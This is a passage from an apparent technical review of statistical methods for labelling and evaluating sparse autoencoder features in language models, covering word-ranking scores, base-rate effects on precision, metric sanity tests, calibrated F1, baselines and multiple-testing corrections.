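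None of these formulas contains a null hypothesis, but Sheridan, Ahmed and Farooque (2025) linked TF-IDF to significance testing in *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme*. An example is a collection of d documents, each L tokens long, in which b documents consist entirely of one word and the rest don't contain it. If chance alone distributed the tokens, the probability that a given document would contain only that word would be about (b/d)^L when b and d are large. The negative logarithm of this approximation is L ln(d/b), which equals the word's TF-IDF in a document that contains only that word.

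Real documents are nothing like this, so a TF-IDF score can't be converted into a p-value. Robertson reviewed attempts to find a theoretical basis for IDF, rejected those based on information theory, and found good support for IDF in the probabilistic model of retrieval. That model also ranks documents, using estimates of how likely each one is to be relevant to a request.

### One word list, four rankings

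Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 of the 1,000,000 tokens in a probing corpus of 1,000 equally long documents. The table gives invented counts for five words and the scores calculated from them. Ormskirk is a town in England.

| Word | Count on firing tokens | Count in corpus | Documents | TF-IDF | Mutual information | Log-odds z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 700 | 60,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.22 | 3.1 |
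| tenant | 150 | 3,000 | 100 | 345 | 2.32 | 14.9 |
| hereby | 120 | 400 | 200 | 193 | 4.91 | 28.7 |
| pursuant | 45 | 90 | 60 | 127 | 5.64 | 18.8 |
| Ormskirk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6.64 | 0.8 |

Each method puts different words at the top. The raw count ranks "the" highest, which suggests the label "function words". TF-IDF ranks "tenant" highest, which suggests "housing". Mutual information ranks "Ormskirk" highest, which suggests "English place names". The log-odds score puts "hereby" and "pursuant" at the top, which suggests "legal wording".

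TF-IDF gives the wrong result here because it doesn't count the tokens on which the feature does not fire. "Tenant" has a high IDF because it occurs in only 100 documents, but it occurs 30 times in each, and the feature fires on only 5% of those occurrences, compared with 30% of the occurrences of "hereby".

The word ranking from class-based TF-IDF depends on the number of classes. If firing tokens and other tokens are the two classes, A, the average number of tokens per class, is 500,000, and "the" ranks first with a weight of 1,564, compared with 856 for "hereby". If 100 features divided the corpus equally, A would be 10,000 and "hereby" would rank first with 391, followed by "tenant" with 220.

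**Pointwise mutual information** compares how often a word and a firing coincide with how often they would coincide if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, f) = log₂ [P(w, f) / (P(w) P(f))].

Here P(w) is the share of all tokens that are word w, P(f) is the share on which the feature fires, and P(w, f) is the share for which both are true. The feature fires on 30% of the occurrences of "hereby" and on 1% of all tokens, so the ratio is 30 and the PMI is log₂ 30, or 4.91.

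The highest possible PMI is log₂(1/P(f)), or 6.64 for this feature. A word reaches this maximum if the feature fires on every occurrence of the word, whether it occurs a thousand times or once. A common word will hardly ever do so by chance, but a word that occurs once has a 1% chance. If the corpus contained 20,000 such words, about 200 would fall on firing tokens by chance and tie for the highest score. The maximum is also higher for features that fire less often, so PMI scores are hard to compare between features.

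Requiring a minimum count removes "Ormskirk", but words that barely pass the minimum may then take its place. Monroe and colleagues suspect this happened in a popular ranking of baby names by parents' education, which required each name to occur only ten times.

**The log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior** is the solution that Monroe and colleagues developed. It adds imaginary occurrences of every word to both sides before comparing them. Let y be the word's count among the n firing tokens and y′ its count among the n′ other tokens. Let α be the number of imaginary occurrences of this word, and α₀ the total for all words. The difference between the two sides is

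δ = ln[(y + α)/(n + α₀ − y − α)] − ln[(y′ + α)/(n′ + α₀ − y′ − α)],

and dividing by its approximate standard error gives the z-score used for ranking:

z = δ / √[1/(y + α) + 1/(y′ + α)].

The imaginary occurrences represent what we would expect before looking at the feature. In the table, each side gets 10,000 imaginary tokens of ordinary text, including 600 occurrences of "the" and four of "hereby". Adding them brings the two rates closer together and lowers the z-score of "the" from 4.4 to 3.1. "Ormskirk" still has a large δ, but its standard error is even larger, so its z-score is only 0.8.

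The Senate speeches produced the same kinds of error as the invented list. When Monroe and colleagues ranked words by the difference in relative frequency, "to" came out as strongly Democratic and "the" as strongly Republican. Simple log-odds favoured odd words such as "bankruptcy" and "Chinese". Dividing the log-odds by their standard error raised the rank of words that plausibly divide the parties on abortion, though some function words remained. Adding a prior based on Senate speech in general then removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the top 20 Republican words and brought in "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary".

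The researchers judged these lists by whether they made sense, since no correct list existed. A z-score of 28.7 also doesn't work as a significance test for a label, because the score treats tokens as independent, as G² does. Shuffling whole documents is therefore still necessary to catch a name repeated many times in one document.

Rarity weighting can also hide a correct label. If "the" accounted for 9,000 of the feature's 10,000 firings, its TF-IDF would still be zero, while its log-odds score would far exceed that of any other word. Many programs delete a list of "stop words" before counting, which has the same drawback. Monroe and colleagues point out that this would remove "her" from the abortion debate, where the word clearly has political content. Since some features respond to pronouns, articles or punctuation, the shrunken log-odds score is the safest default of the four.

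### Features that fire on almost everything

Features vary in frequency just as words do. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) apply IDF to features in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. Their method, SAE-IDF, finds counterparts in different formal systems, such as the same theorem written for two proof checkers, or the class "trainstation" in one database and "RailwayStation" in another.

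A language model reads each item in its original context, and an SAE converts the model's activations into a list of feature values. SAE-IDF multiplies the value of each feature f by

IDF(f) = max(0, log[N/(1 + df(f))]),

where df(f) is the number of items, out of N in a reference collection, on which the feature fires. A feature that fires on every item gets a weight of zero. The method then ranks the candidates by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers agree in their proportions.

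Yang and colleagues tested SAE-IDF on 12 tasks involving mathematics, computer programs, tables, knowledge graphs, translated terms and biomedical vocabularies. It beat the model's ordinary activations on all 12 tasks with Gemma-2-9B and on 11 with Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows some of the Gemma results. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, which are 1 if the right counterpart always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Lean, Isabelle, HOL Light and Metamath are systems for writing and checking proofs.

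| Task | TF-IDF on words | Ordinary activations | SAE features, unweighted | SAE-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to Isabelle | 0.772 | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| Lean to HOL Light | 0.669 | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Lean to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.468 | 0.454 | 0.449 | 0.464 |

Unweighted SAE features did worse than ordinary activations on all four of these tasks, because a few very common features dominated the comparison. Features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text accounted for 56–91% of the similarity between correctly matched items before weighting, depending on the task, and for at most 6% after weighting.

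One of these features also shows how a base rate can reveal a bad label. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatic labels for SAE features, labels it "mathematical or programming notation". But the feature fires on 99% of the tokens in the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and most of those tokens are neither mathematics nor code. The label may fit the excerpts the explainer saw, but it can't describe most of the firings.

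SAE-IDF brought little benefit where ordinary words already identified the match. Translated programs usually keep their variable names, and TF-IDF on words scored slightly higher than SAE-IDF in five of the seven programming languages. On the Metamath task, where SAE-IDF outperformed ordinary activations by the most, word TF-IDF came within 0.05 of it. In a side experiment that matched brand names of drugs to generic names, comparing the text directly scored 0.762, while SAE-IDF scored 0.448. All the methods scored near chance when matching different notations for the same molecule.

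The scores also depended on which texts were used to measure rarity. The main results used document frequencies from the items in each task. When Yang and colleagues used frequencies from the Pile instead, the Metamath score fell from 0.661 to 0.190, because the features common to all mathematical statements are much less common in general text. An analyst who wants to know what distinguishes one legal feature from another should likewise measure rarity within legal text. A weight resembling PMI, the logarithm of the ratio of a feature's firing rate on the item to its background rate, scored only 0.102 on Metamath. It came close to IDF on several other tasks, so the Metamath result doesn't show that PMI is worse in general.

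### Finding the features of one subject

Researchers who study a single subject need to separate its features from the thousands that respond to grammar, punctuation or formatting. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, did this for biology. They recorded SAE features from two layers of a Gemma model on a biology textbook and, for contrast, on textbooks of world history and geology. They then shortlisted features using three properties:

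- *Support* is how much the feature fires in the biology book. The researchers set minimum values for its firing rate and total activation, then dropped the bottom 20% of the remaining features in each layer.
- *Enrichment* is how much more characteristic the feature is of the biology book than of the other two.
- *Localisation* is how far its firing concentrates in particular chapters or sections.

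Enrichment is keyness calculated for features instead of words, and the support requirement excludes features equivalent to "Ormskirk". Localisation reverses the usual preference for even dispersion, because a feature that fires mainly in the chapter on breathing may well represent something about breathing, whereas a word that occurs in only one chapter is a poor label for a feature that fires throughout a book. The localised feature may instead represent a phrase that happens to recur in that chapter, and these statistics can't rule that out.

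Winnicki and colleagues ranked the features by enrichment and localisation and kept the top 30,000. The list would have contained 30,000 features even if the model had learned no biology, so they treated it only as a first pass. They then used a language model to judge, from example sentences for each feature, whether the labelled concept was visible in the sentences, whether it belonged to biology, and whether it fitted the biology passages better than the contrasting ones.

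The final features fell into groups that matched the book's chapters and sections. The researchers had already favoured features that fire in particular chapters, so this match is weaker evidence than it seems. The choice of contrast books also affects the results. A feature for fossils could rank low because geology books also discuss fossils, while a feature for chemical formulas might be mistaken for a biology feature because history books rarely contain formulas.

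### Labels that many features share

A label can describe a feature accurately and still fail to distinguish it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measured how often this happens among 722 SAE features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Experts had labelled the features by hand for Sparse Feature Circuits, a project that traces how features contribute to a model's behaviour.

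The experts used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features at 18 places in the two networks.

McCann's main calculation is easier to understand in terms of IDF. If features are the documents and labels are the words, a label used for n of N features has a weight of log₂(N/n) bits, where each bit halves the number of features left to consider. "Plural nouns" has a weight of log₂(722/101), or 2.84 bits. A label used only once has a weight of log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits, which is enough to identify the feature. The average over all 722 features is 6.65 bits, 70% of the maximum. The missing 2.85 bits mean that a reader who knows the label still has to choose among about seven features. The 101 "plural nouns" features account for about a third of this shortfall.

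Detection, in which a judge uses the label to pick out excerpts where the feature fires, does not reveal the problem, because each of the 101 features could score highly if it fires on plural nouns. McCann proposes two corrections.

One option is a penalty for cluster size, which divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. If 101 features share the label "plural nouns", a score of 0.9 would become about 0.009. The penalty requires no new calls to a judge, but it is crude. It lowers the score of a label that may be true of all 101 features, and it grows as researchers label more features. Changing "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural" would also avoid it altogether.

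The other correction, the discrimination score, tests whether the label separates the feature from its closest neighbours. For a feature f, a program finds perhaps eight features that fire on sets of texts most similar to f's. For each neighbour g, it draws several pairs of texts, one on which f fires and g doesn't, and one on which g fires and f doesn't. A judge who sees only f's label estimates how likely f is to fire on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher estimate to the text that activates f, averaged over the neighbours.

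Suppose feature f fires on plural nouns in algebra and feature g fires on plural nouns in recipes. The label "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 because the judge can only guess, while "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. This method differs from tests that use hard negative examples, which are texts chosen to resemble those that activate the feature, because it compares the feature with particular other features.

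McCann has not yet tried the discrimination score on real features, but estimates that with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it would take about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. A good label would also score low if two features did almost the same thing, since no short description could separate them. The repetition would then reflect the network, and the label would not need correcting.

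### Is label sharing a general problem?

McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat at least as often as these human ones, because explainers are given fewer examples and are not scored on how distinctive their descriptions are. This is plausible but untested. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion three-word strings, so the repetition has more to do with which descriptions people choose than with the shortage of short descriptions that McCann also cites. An explainer that writes full sentences may rarely repeat one exactly, even if many of its sentences mean the same thing.

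Exact label matching wrongly separates some similar features and groups some different ones. It counts "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as three labels, although they could reasonably form one group of 41 features. It also ignores notes that the experts added to 70 features. Some "plural nouns" features had notes such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages", which would help tell them apart. McCann's totals also contain a small discrepancy. The paper reports 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which would leave 746 features instead of 722.

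The choice of features is a more serious limitation. The 15 most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, and together they cover 326 features, or 45%. A project that traces how a model handles grammar would collect many such features. McCann acknowledges a similar effect when comparing the two models. Labels resolved 62% of the possible information for Gemma and 81% for Pythia, largely because more of the Gemma features came from the same conceptual area. The 82.1% figure therefore can't represent a whole SAE, and a random sample of its features could give a very different result.

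Some of the sharing also comes from combining two models and many layers. Each SAE feature belongs to one place in one network, so stating that place alongside the label would separate many of the duplicates with no extra work. Some duplicates would remain. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 places, so at least one place must have six or more, and all ten features labeled "she" are in the same place.

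## How does rarity distort the score of a label?

Tests of labels usually compare a few dozen excerpts that activate the feature with a similar number that don't. In ordinary text the two groups are nowhere near equal, because most features fire rarely. A label that does well in the test can therefore be wrong almost every time it applies. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens. Its label applies to 95% of these tokens, but also to 2% of the tokens on which the feature does not fire. In a corpus of 1,000,000 tokens, this invented example gives the following counts:

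| | Label applies | Label does not apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Feature does not fire | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of firing tokens to which the label applies and the share of other tokens to which it does not. Here it is (0.95 + 0.98)/2, or 0.965. Precision is only 950/20,930, or about 4.5%, so predicting that the feature fires wherever the label applies would be wrong for about 21 of every 22 of those tokens.

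If r is the recall, a the false-alarm rate (the share of non-firing tokens to which the label applies) and π the share of tokens on which the feature fires, then

precision = rπ / [rπ + a(1 − π)].

In the next table, r stays at 0.95 and a at 0.02, and only π changes. Balanced accuracy is 0.965 in every row. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

| Share of tokens on which the feature fires | Precision | F1 |
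|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 0.045 | 0.087 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.009 |

The label is still useful despite its precision of 4.5%. It applies to 95% of firing tokens but only 2.1% of all tokens, so it is 45 times as common where the feature fires as in the corpus as a whole. It probably names the right subject too broadly, as "sport" would for a feature that fires on cricket scores. People can use the label to learn what a text is about once the feature has fired, but not to predict when it will fire.

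Small balanced samples are still common. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each label on up to 50 activating examples and 50 random inactive ones, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses ten random inactive sentences, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four active and four inactive passages. If a label wrongly fits 2% of inactive examples, the chance of seeing no false alarms is 36% with 50 inactive examples, 82% with ten and 92% with four. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, an analyst would need to test about 3,000 random inactive examples without an error.

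The base rate also depends on the unit of text. *Beyond Token Scale* uses 128-token passages. A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens would fire at least once in about 12% of these passages if its firings were independent, and in fewer if they cluster, so precision measured on passages isn't comparable to precision measured on tokens.

### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 ways of scoring labels, including those used in 19 earlier studies. They wanted to know whether each score drops when a correct label becomes too narrow or too broad. Their procedure has four steps:

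1. Take a feature and the concept that matches it, and compute the score.
2. Damage the record of which inputs contain the concept. In the *missing-labels test*, erase each positive entry with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the *extra-labels test*, mark random inputs as positive until there are about twice as many positives, which imitates a label that is too broad.
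3. Compute the score again and check whether it has fallen by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat this for many features and record the share whose score fell.

A score passes if this share exceeds 90% in both tests, on real features and on simulated ones. The real features came from eight settings in vision and language. The simulated ones fired exactly when their concept was present, and the concepts ranged from those present in half of all inputs to those present in 0.01%.

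The table shows results for the real features, except in the last column, which comes from a separate experiment on features whose correct concepts are known. AUC is the probability that a random firing input fits the concept better than a random non-firing one. AUPRC summarises the label's precision at different levels of recall.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
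| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.798 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |

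Only the first five metrics pass. Recall never falls when a label becomes broader, so it fails the extra-labels test completely. Precision has the opposite problem, because it stays about the same when half of a concept's positive entries are erased at random. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, since F1 = 2 IoU/(1 + IoU).

Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC fail the extra-labels test when the concept is rare. In one simulation, a concept is present in 1,000 of 1,000,000 inputs, and a feature fires on exactly those inputs. The test adds about 1,000 wrong labels, so precision falls from 1 to 0.5. These errors affect only 0.1% of the 999,000 inputs on which the feature doesn't fire, so accuracy falls only to 0.999 and balanced accuracy to 0.9995. F1 falls much further, to 0.67, as do IoU, to 0.5, and correlation, to 0.71. When a concept is present in at least 10% of inputs, nearly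 all the scores other than recall pass this test.

The cut-off of 0.001 is somewhat arbitrary. Balanced accuracy does fall slightly in this example, so with unlimited data it would still be higher for the correct label, but no test with 100 examples can detect a fall of 0.0005. The random extra labels are also artificial. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced them with real broader categories in one image classifier, balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons, up from 0%, and AUC fell for 52%, up from 17%. Both scores still failed, though less badly.

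For the experiment on known concepts, the researchers mostly used neurons whose function is fixed by design, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0. The five scores that passed the earlier tests did best, but precision, which had failed one of those tests, came close to F1. Output neurons may also differ from the hidden features that people usually want to label.

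Cosine similarity is also flawed because it changes when a constant is added to a feature's activations. In one model, adding 1 to every activation lowered cosine similarity's result on the known concepts from at least 0.90 to below 0.05, while the other scores didn't change. The added constant has no functional importance, because the next layer can cancel it. Correlation is safer because it subtracts the average first.

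### Oversampling the strongest activations

Even correlation can fail when the sample is badly chosen. In top-and-random sampling, which OpenAI used to score its GPT-2 labels, half of the test inputs come from the feature's strongest activations and half from the data at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, the share of features for which correlation detected the extra labels fell from 99.9% to 60.3%.

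This happens because the extra labels rarely reach the sample. If a concept is present in 1% of inputs, doubling its labels gives each random input a 1% chance of receiving a wrong one. The chance that at least one of 25 random inputs receives a wrong label is 22%, and in the researchers' simulation the score fell in 22.6% of cases. For a concept present in 0.1% of inputs, these figures are 2.5% and 2.7%. In all other cases, the score barely distinguishes the correct label from one twice as broad. This would explain why Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that some of OpenAI's labels with very high correlations had fairly low F1 scores.

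The analyst can correct the bias by weighting each test input by the number of corpus inputs it represents. In our example at the start, a test with 50 firing and 50 non-firing tokens would give each firing token a weight of 20 and each non-firing token a weight of 19,980. If the judge wrongly applies the label to one non-firing token, this counts as 19,980 errors, and the estimated precision is 4.5%, which is correct. But if the judge makes no such error, the estimate is 100%, and if it makes two, the estimate is 2.3%. The correction removes the bias but leaves a very noisy estimate, and the rarer the concept, the more data the analyst needs to get a stable score.

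### Adjusting F1 to a common base rate

F1 passes both sanity tests, but its value still depends on how common the concept is. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a calibrated version to choose labels for SAE features from the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They treat the feature as a detector of the tag, so a false positive (FP) is a post on which the feature fires but which lacks the tag. A false negative (FN) is a tagged post on which it does not fire, and a true positive (TP) is a tagged post on which it does. The calibrated score is

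F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + w FP + FN), where w = (1 − π₀)π / [π₀(1 − π)].

Here π is the share of posts that have the tag, and π₀ is a reference share, the same for every tag. The weight w scales the number of false positives to what it would be if the share of posts with the tag were π₀.

Suppose two features each fire on 90% of the posts with their own tag and 1% of the rest. Of 100,000 posts, 10,000 have one tag and 100 have the other. The ordinary F1 is 0.90 for the common tag and 0.15 for the rare one, although both features detect their tags equally well. With π₀ set to 0.001, as in the study, both have a calibrated F1 of 0.15.

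The formula also works for a balanced test of a written label, if the firing tokens are the positives and π₀ is the feature's real firing rate. With 1,000 firing and 1,000 non-firing tokens, the label in our opening example would have an ordinary F1 of 0.96 and a calibrated F1 of 0.087, the same as its F1 in the full corpus. Using each feature's own firing rate shows how its label would perform in ordinary text. A single reference rate is better for comparing features, because rare features then don't get lower scores just for being rare.

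Jørgensen and Hansen applied their method to 11 forums and two layers of the language model Gemma 2. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature fired, and tried 19 thresholds, from 5% to 95%, for counting the post as a detection. They excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed unlikely to influence the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of features and tags. They tuned the method on one layer and seven forums and held back the other layer and the other four forums.

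To test the labels, they forced each feature to a high value while the model wrote, and had GPT-4o rate the text. The labelled concept appeared almost as reliably as when they asked the model to include it. For 100 random features with labels from Neuronpedia, it appeared clearly less reliably than when they asked for it. This is good evidence that many of the chosen labels also describe how the features affect the output.

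The improvement in steering is weaker evidence for calibration itself, because part of it came from choosing better features. The selected features steered the model better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. The researchers report that results depended heavily on π₀, and that 0.001 worked much better than 0.5. A low π₀ penalises false positives heavily, which favours high thresholds that exclude posts mentioning a topic only in passing.

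Calibration can't make up for a lack of positive examples. In a simulation with 10,000 points, the calibrated score varied erratically when fewer than about 40 were positive. The researchers therefore required 50 posts per tag, but this rule also removes the rarest concepts.

### Negative examples that resemble the positive ones

Football and tennis reports will show that "sport" is too broad a label for a feature that fires only on cricket scores, but random text seldom will. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select such negative examples automatically by finding sentences that are close in meaning to the activating ones but do not activate the feature. They report that this test revealed biases in existing labelling methods, whose labels tended to be too broad. They also found that labels improved when the explainer built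 them from separate components and refined them repeatedly in a tree structure. McCann describes the test as a correction for the bias of detection scores towards recall.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also uses close negatives, adding up to 50 examples on which the labeled feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) shows people a label and two texts with similar meanings and asks which one activates the feature. Each of three annotators judged 50 features, so guessing would get about 25 right. They chose correctly more often with labels from the paper's own method than with labels from competing methods.

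A test needs far fewer negative examples to show that a label is too broad if those examples are near misses. Suppose the false alarms in our opening example all come from near misses, which make up 4% of non-firing tokens, and the label wrongly applies to half of them. On average, a test would produce one false alarm with 50 random negatives and 25 with 50 near misses. Balanced accuracy would fall from 0.965 to 0.725.

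However, a false-alarm rate of 50% on near misses corresponds to a rate of 2% in ordinary text, where near misses make up 4% of the non-firing tokens (0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02). The analyst needs to know that share to calculate precision. Scores also depend on how the researchers find the negatives. Sentences with similar meanings are a hard test for a label about a subject, but may be easy for a label such as "the second word of a list". Labels tested on different kinds of close negatives therefore can't be ranked against one another.

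### What balanced samples are still good for

Random sampling is expensive for rare features. To find 50 tokens on which our example feature fires, a judge would have to read about 50,000 random tokens in context, compared with 100 for a balanced test. Many projects cannot afford this for thousands of features. Labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would already cost $8,500, by EleutherAI's estimate.

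For the rarest features, even collecting positive examples is difficult. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* recorded activations on 10 million tokens, which would contain about ten examples of a feature that fires once in a million tokens. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* aimed for 250 features that fired at least once in its texts. This required drawing 300 features at random from the language model Pythia, but 2,000 from Apertus. Average scores from such studies describe only the features common enough to test.

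A balanced sample gives a fair estimate of recall if its activating examples are drawn from the feature's whole range of activations, and a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate if its inactive examples are random. Neither estimate depends on the base rate. Researchers should therefore report both, along with how often the feature fires, so readers can calculate precision. Balanced tests are also an easy way to reject bad labels, since a label with a recall of 0.3 on the test won't have higher recall in ordinary text.

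Balanced accuracy is much less useful for choosing between two labels, even for the same feature. A narrower label than the one in our example might have a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The broad label has the higher balanced accuracy (0.965 versus 0.90), but in ordinary text the narrow label has much higher precision (44% versus 4.5%) and F1 (0.57 versus 0.087).

One low-effort solution is to measure precision on a separate sample of texts to which the label applies. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having a language model write these texts and combining the result with a recall estimate from real activating examples. This works only if the generated texts resemble real texts that fit the label. A model asked for sentences about sport may write mostly about football, which would make the precision estimate for the cricket feature misleading.

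### Baselines for every score

A label's score means little unless we know what a label that carries no information about the feature would score on the same test. Three simple baselines are useful for this comparison.

For a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, always answering "no" is 99.9% accurate, while the label in our example is only 98.0% accurate. *Beyond Token Scale* avoids this problem by taking the harmonic mean of the share of active passages that the label matches and the share of inactive passages that it rejects. Always answering "no" or always answering "yes" then scores zero. But a label with rates of 0.95 and 0.98 would score 0.96 however rare the feature is, so this score doesn't correct for rarity. When most test items are positive, always answering "yes" is the stronger baseline. It would be 71% accurate on EleutherAI's fifty activating and twenty inactive excerpts.

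**The feature's most frequent token** can serve as a label. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens, 400 of which are "Monday", and that "Monday" occurs 500 times in the corpus. The label "days of the week" covers 950 of the firings but applies to 3,000 tokens, so its F1 is 0.48. The label "the word Monday" scores higher, at 0.53. The broader label may still be more informative, but its score gives no evidence that the feature represents the days of the week in general. Labels for more abstract concepts can have the same problem. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting a few associated tokens into other text activated between 45% and 90% of candidate "reasoning" features.

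Scoring a feature with **a label borrowed from another feature** shows how much of the score depends on the label's content. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) used Jev, a commercial model, to predict activations for 49 GPT-2 features. The average correlation with the real activations was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled among the features. A random label is easy to beat because it usually concerns a different subject. A label from a feature that fires on similar text is harder to beat, and would expose labels as unspecific as McCann's "plural nouns". Networks with randomised weights provide a baseline for the features themselves rather than their labels.

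Chen also found that the way researchers build a test can give away the answers. In fuzzing, for example, the judge checks marked words. In the tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features, the software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in activating excerpts and 3.6 in the others. A rule that only counted marks, given the number in each inactive excerpt, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the label or the text, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language-model judges.

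The judges don't seem to have relied much on this clue. When Chen gave both kinds of excerpt the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the balanced accuracy of the one original judge that Chen could rerun changed by only 0.001. Chen also did not find that such clues had changed the ranking of features. Even so, a balanced accuracy of 0.838 on the original test isn't evidence for a label by itself if counting marks does better. Chen recommends publishing the best result from such a rule beside every score, and treating a score as evidence only if the real label beats that rule and a shuffled label does not.

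Top-and-random samples contain a similar clue, because knowing which excerpts activate a feature strongly is enough to get a fairly high correlation. For 400 of OpenAI's neurons, Chen used each excerpt's true average activation as the prediction for every token in it. These predictions had a correlation of 0.288 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. A label that identifies the right excerpts deserves some credit, but Chen's predictions contain no information about which words in an excerpt activate the neuron. Chen therefore recommends also reporting the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average from both the real and predicted activations.

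## How many false labels come from searching many features and concepts?

Suppose a labelling program tests each of an SAE's 32,768 features against 1,000 concepts, which makes about 33 million pairs. If no feature had any connection to any concept, about 1.6 million pairs would still have a p-value below 0.05. That is about 50 concepts per feature, so practically every feature would get a label that looked significant, and every label would be false. If the program instead tested one concept per feature, chosen in advance, only about 1,640 features would get a false label.

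*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells a well-known example of this mistake from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis at the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

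### Limiting the chance of any false finding

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. If each of m tests uses the threshold α/m, the expected number of false positives is at most α, so the chance of one or more, called the family-wise error rate (FWER), is also at most α. This bound holds even if the tests are related, as they are when two concepts overlap. For 33 million pairs and an α of 0.05, the threshold is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to a G² of 36.5.

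In the keyness example, word A was three times as frequent on firing tokens as elsewhere, while "the" was only slightly more frequent. The table gives both words' p-values before and after dividing G² by 2.9 to correct for words clustering in documents.

| | Tokens treated as independent | Corrected for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Word A | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| "the" | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.015 |

The word "the" fails the Bonferroni threshold in both columns. Word A passes easily if tokens are independent, but fails after the clustering correction. That correction multiplies word A's p-value by about 54 million, while Bonferroni divides the threshold by 33 million, so correcting only for the number of tests misses the larger problem. With about twice as many documents, word A would pass even with both corrections.

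The result also depends on which tests the analyst counts. An analyst studying only this feature, with 1,000 candidate words, would use a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Word A would then pass in both columns, and "the" would pass if the analyst ignored clustering.

Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni and controls the same error rate. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used Holm's method to look for SAE features that fire differently when GPT-2 small makes a mistake. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Of 24,576 features, 146 passed the corrected threshold, and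 105 reached a large effect size. Without a correction, about 1,230 features would have passed at 0.05 by chance.

### Limiting the share of false findings

A catalogue of 30,000 labels can be useful even if some of them are wrong. For this purpose, the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among all those reported, is a more natural target than the FWER. The usual method is the procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995:

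1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose the FDR to allow, q.
3. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m.
4. Report the first k findings.

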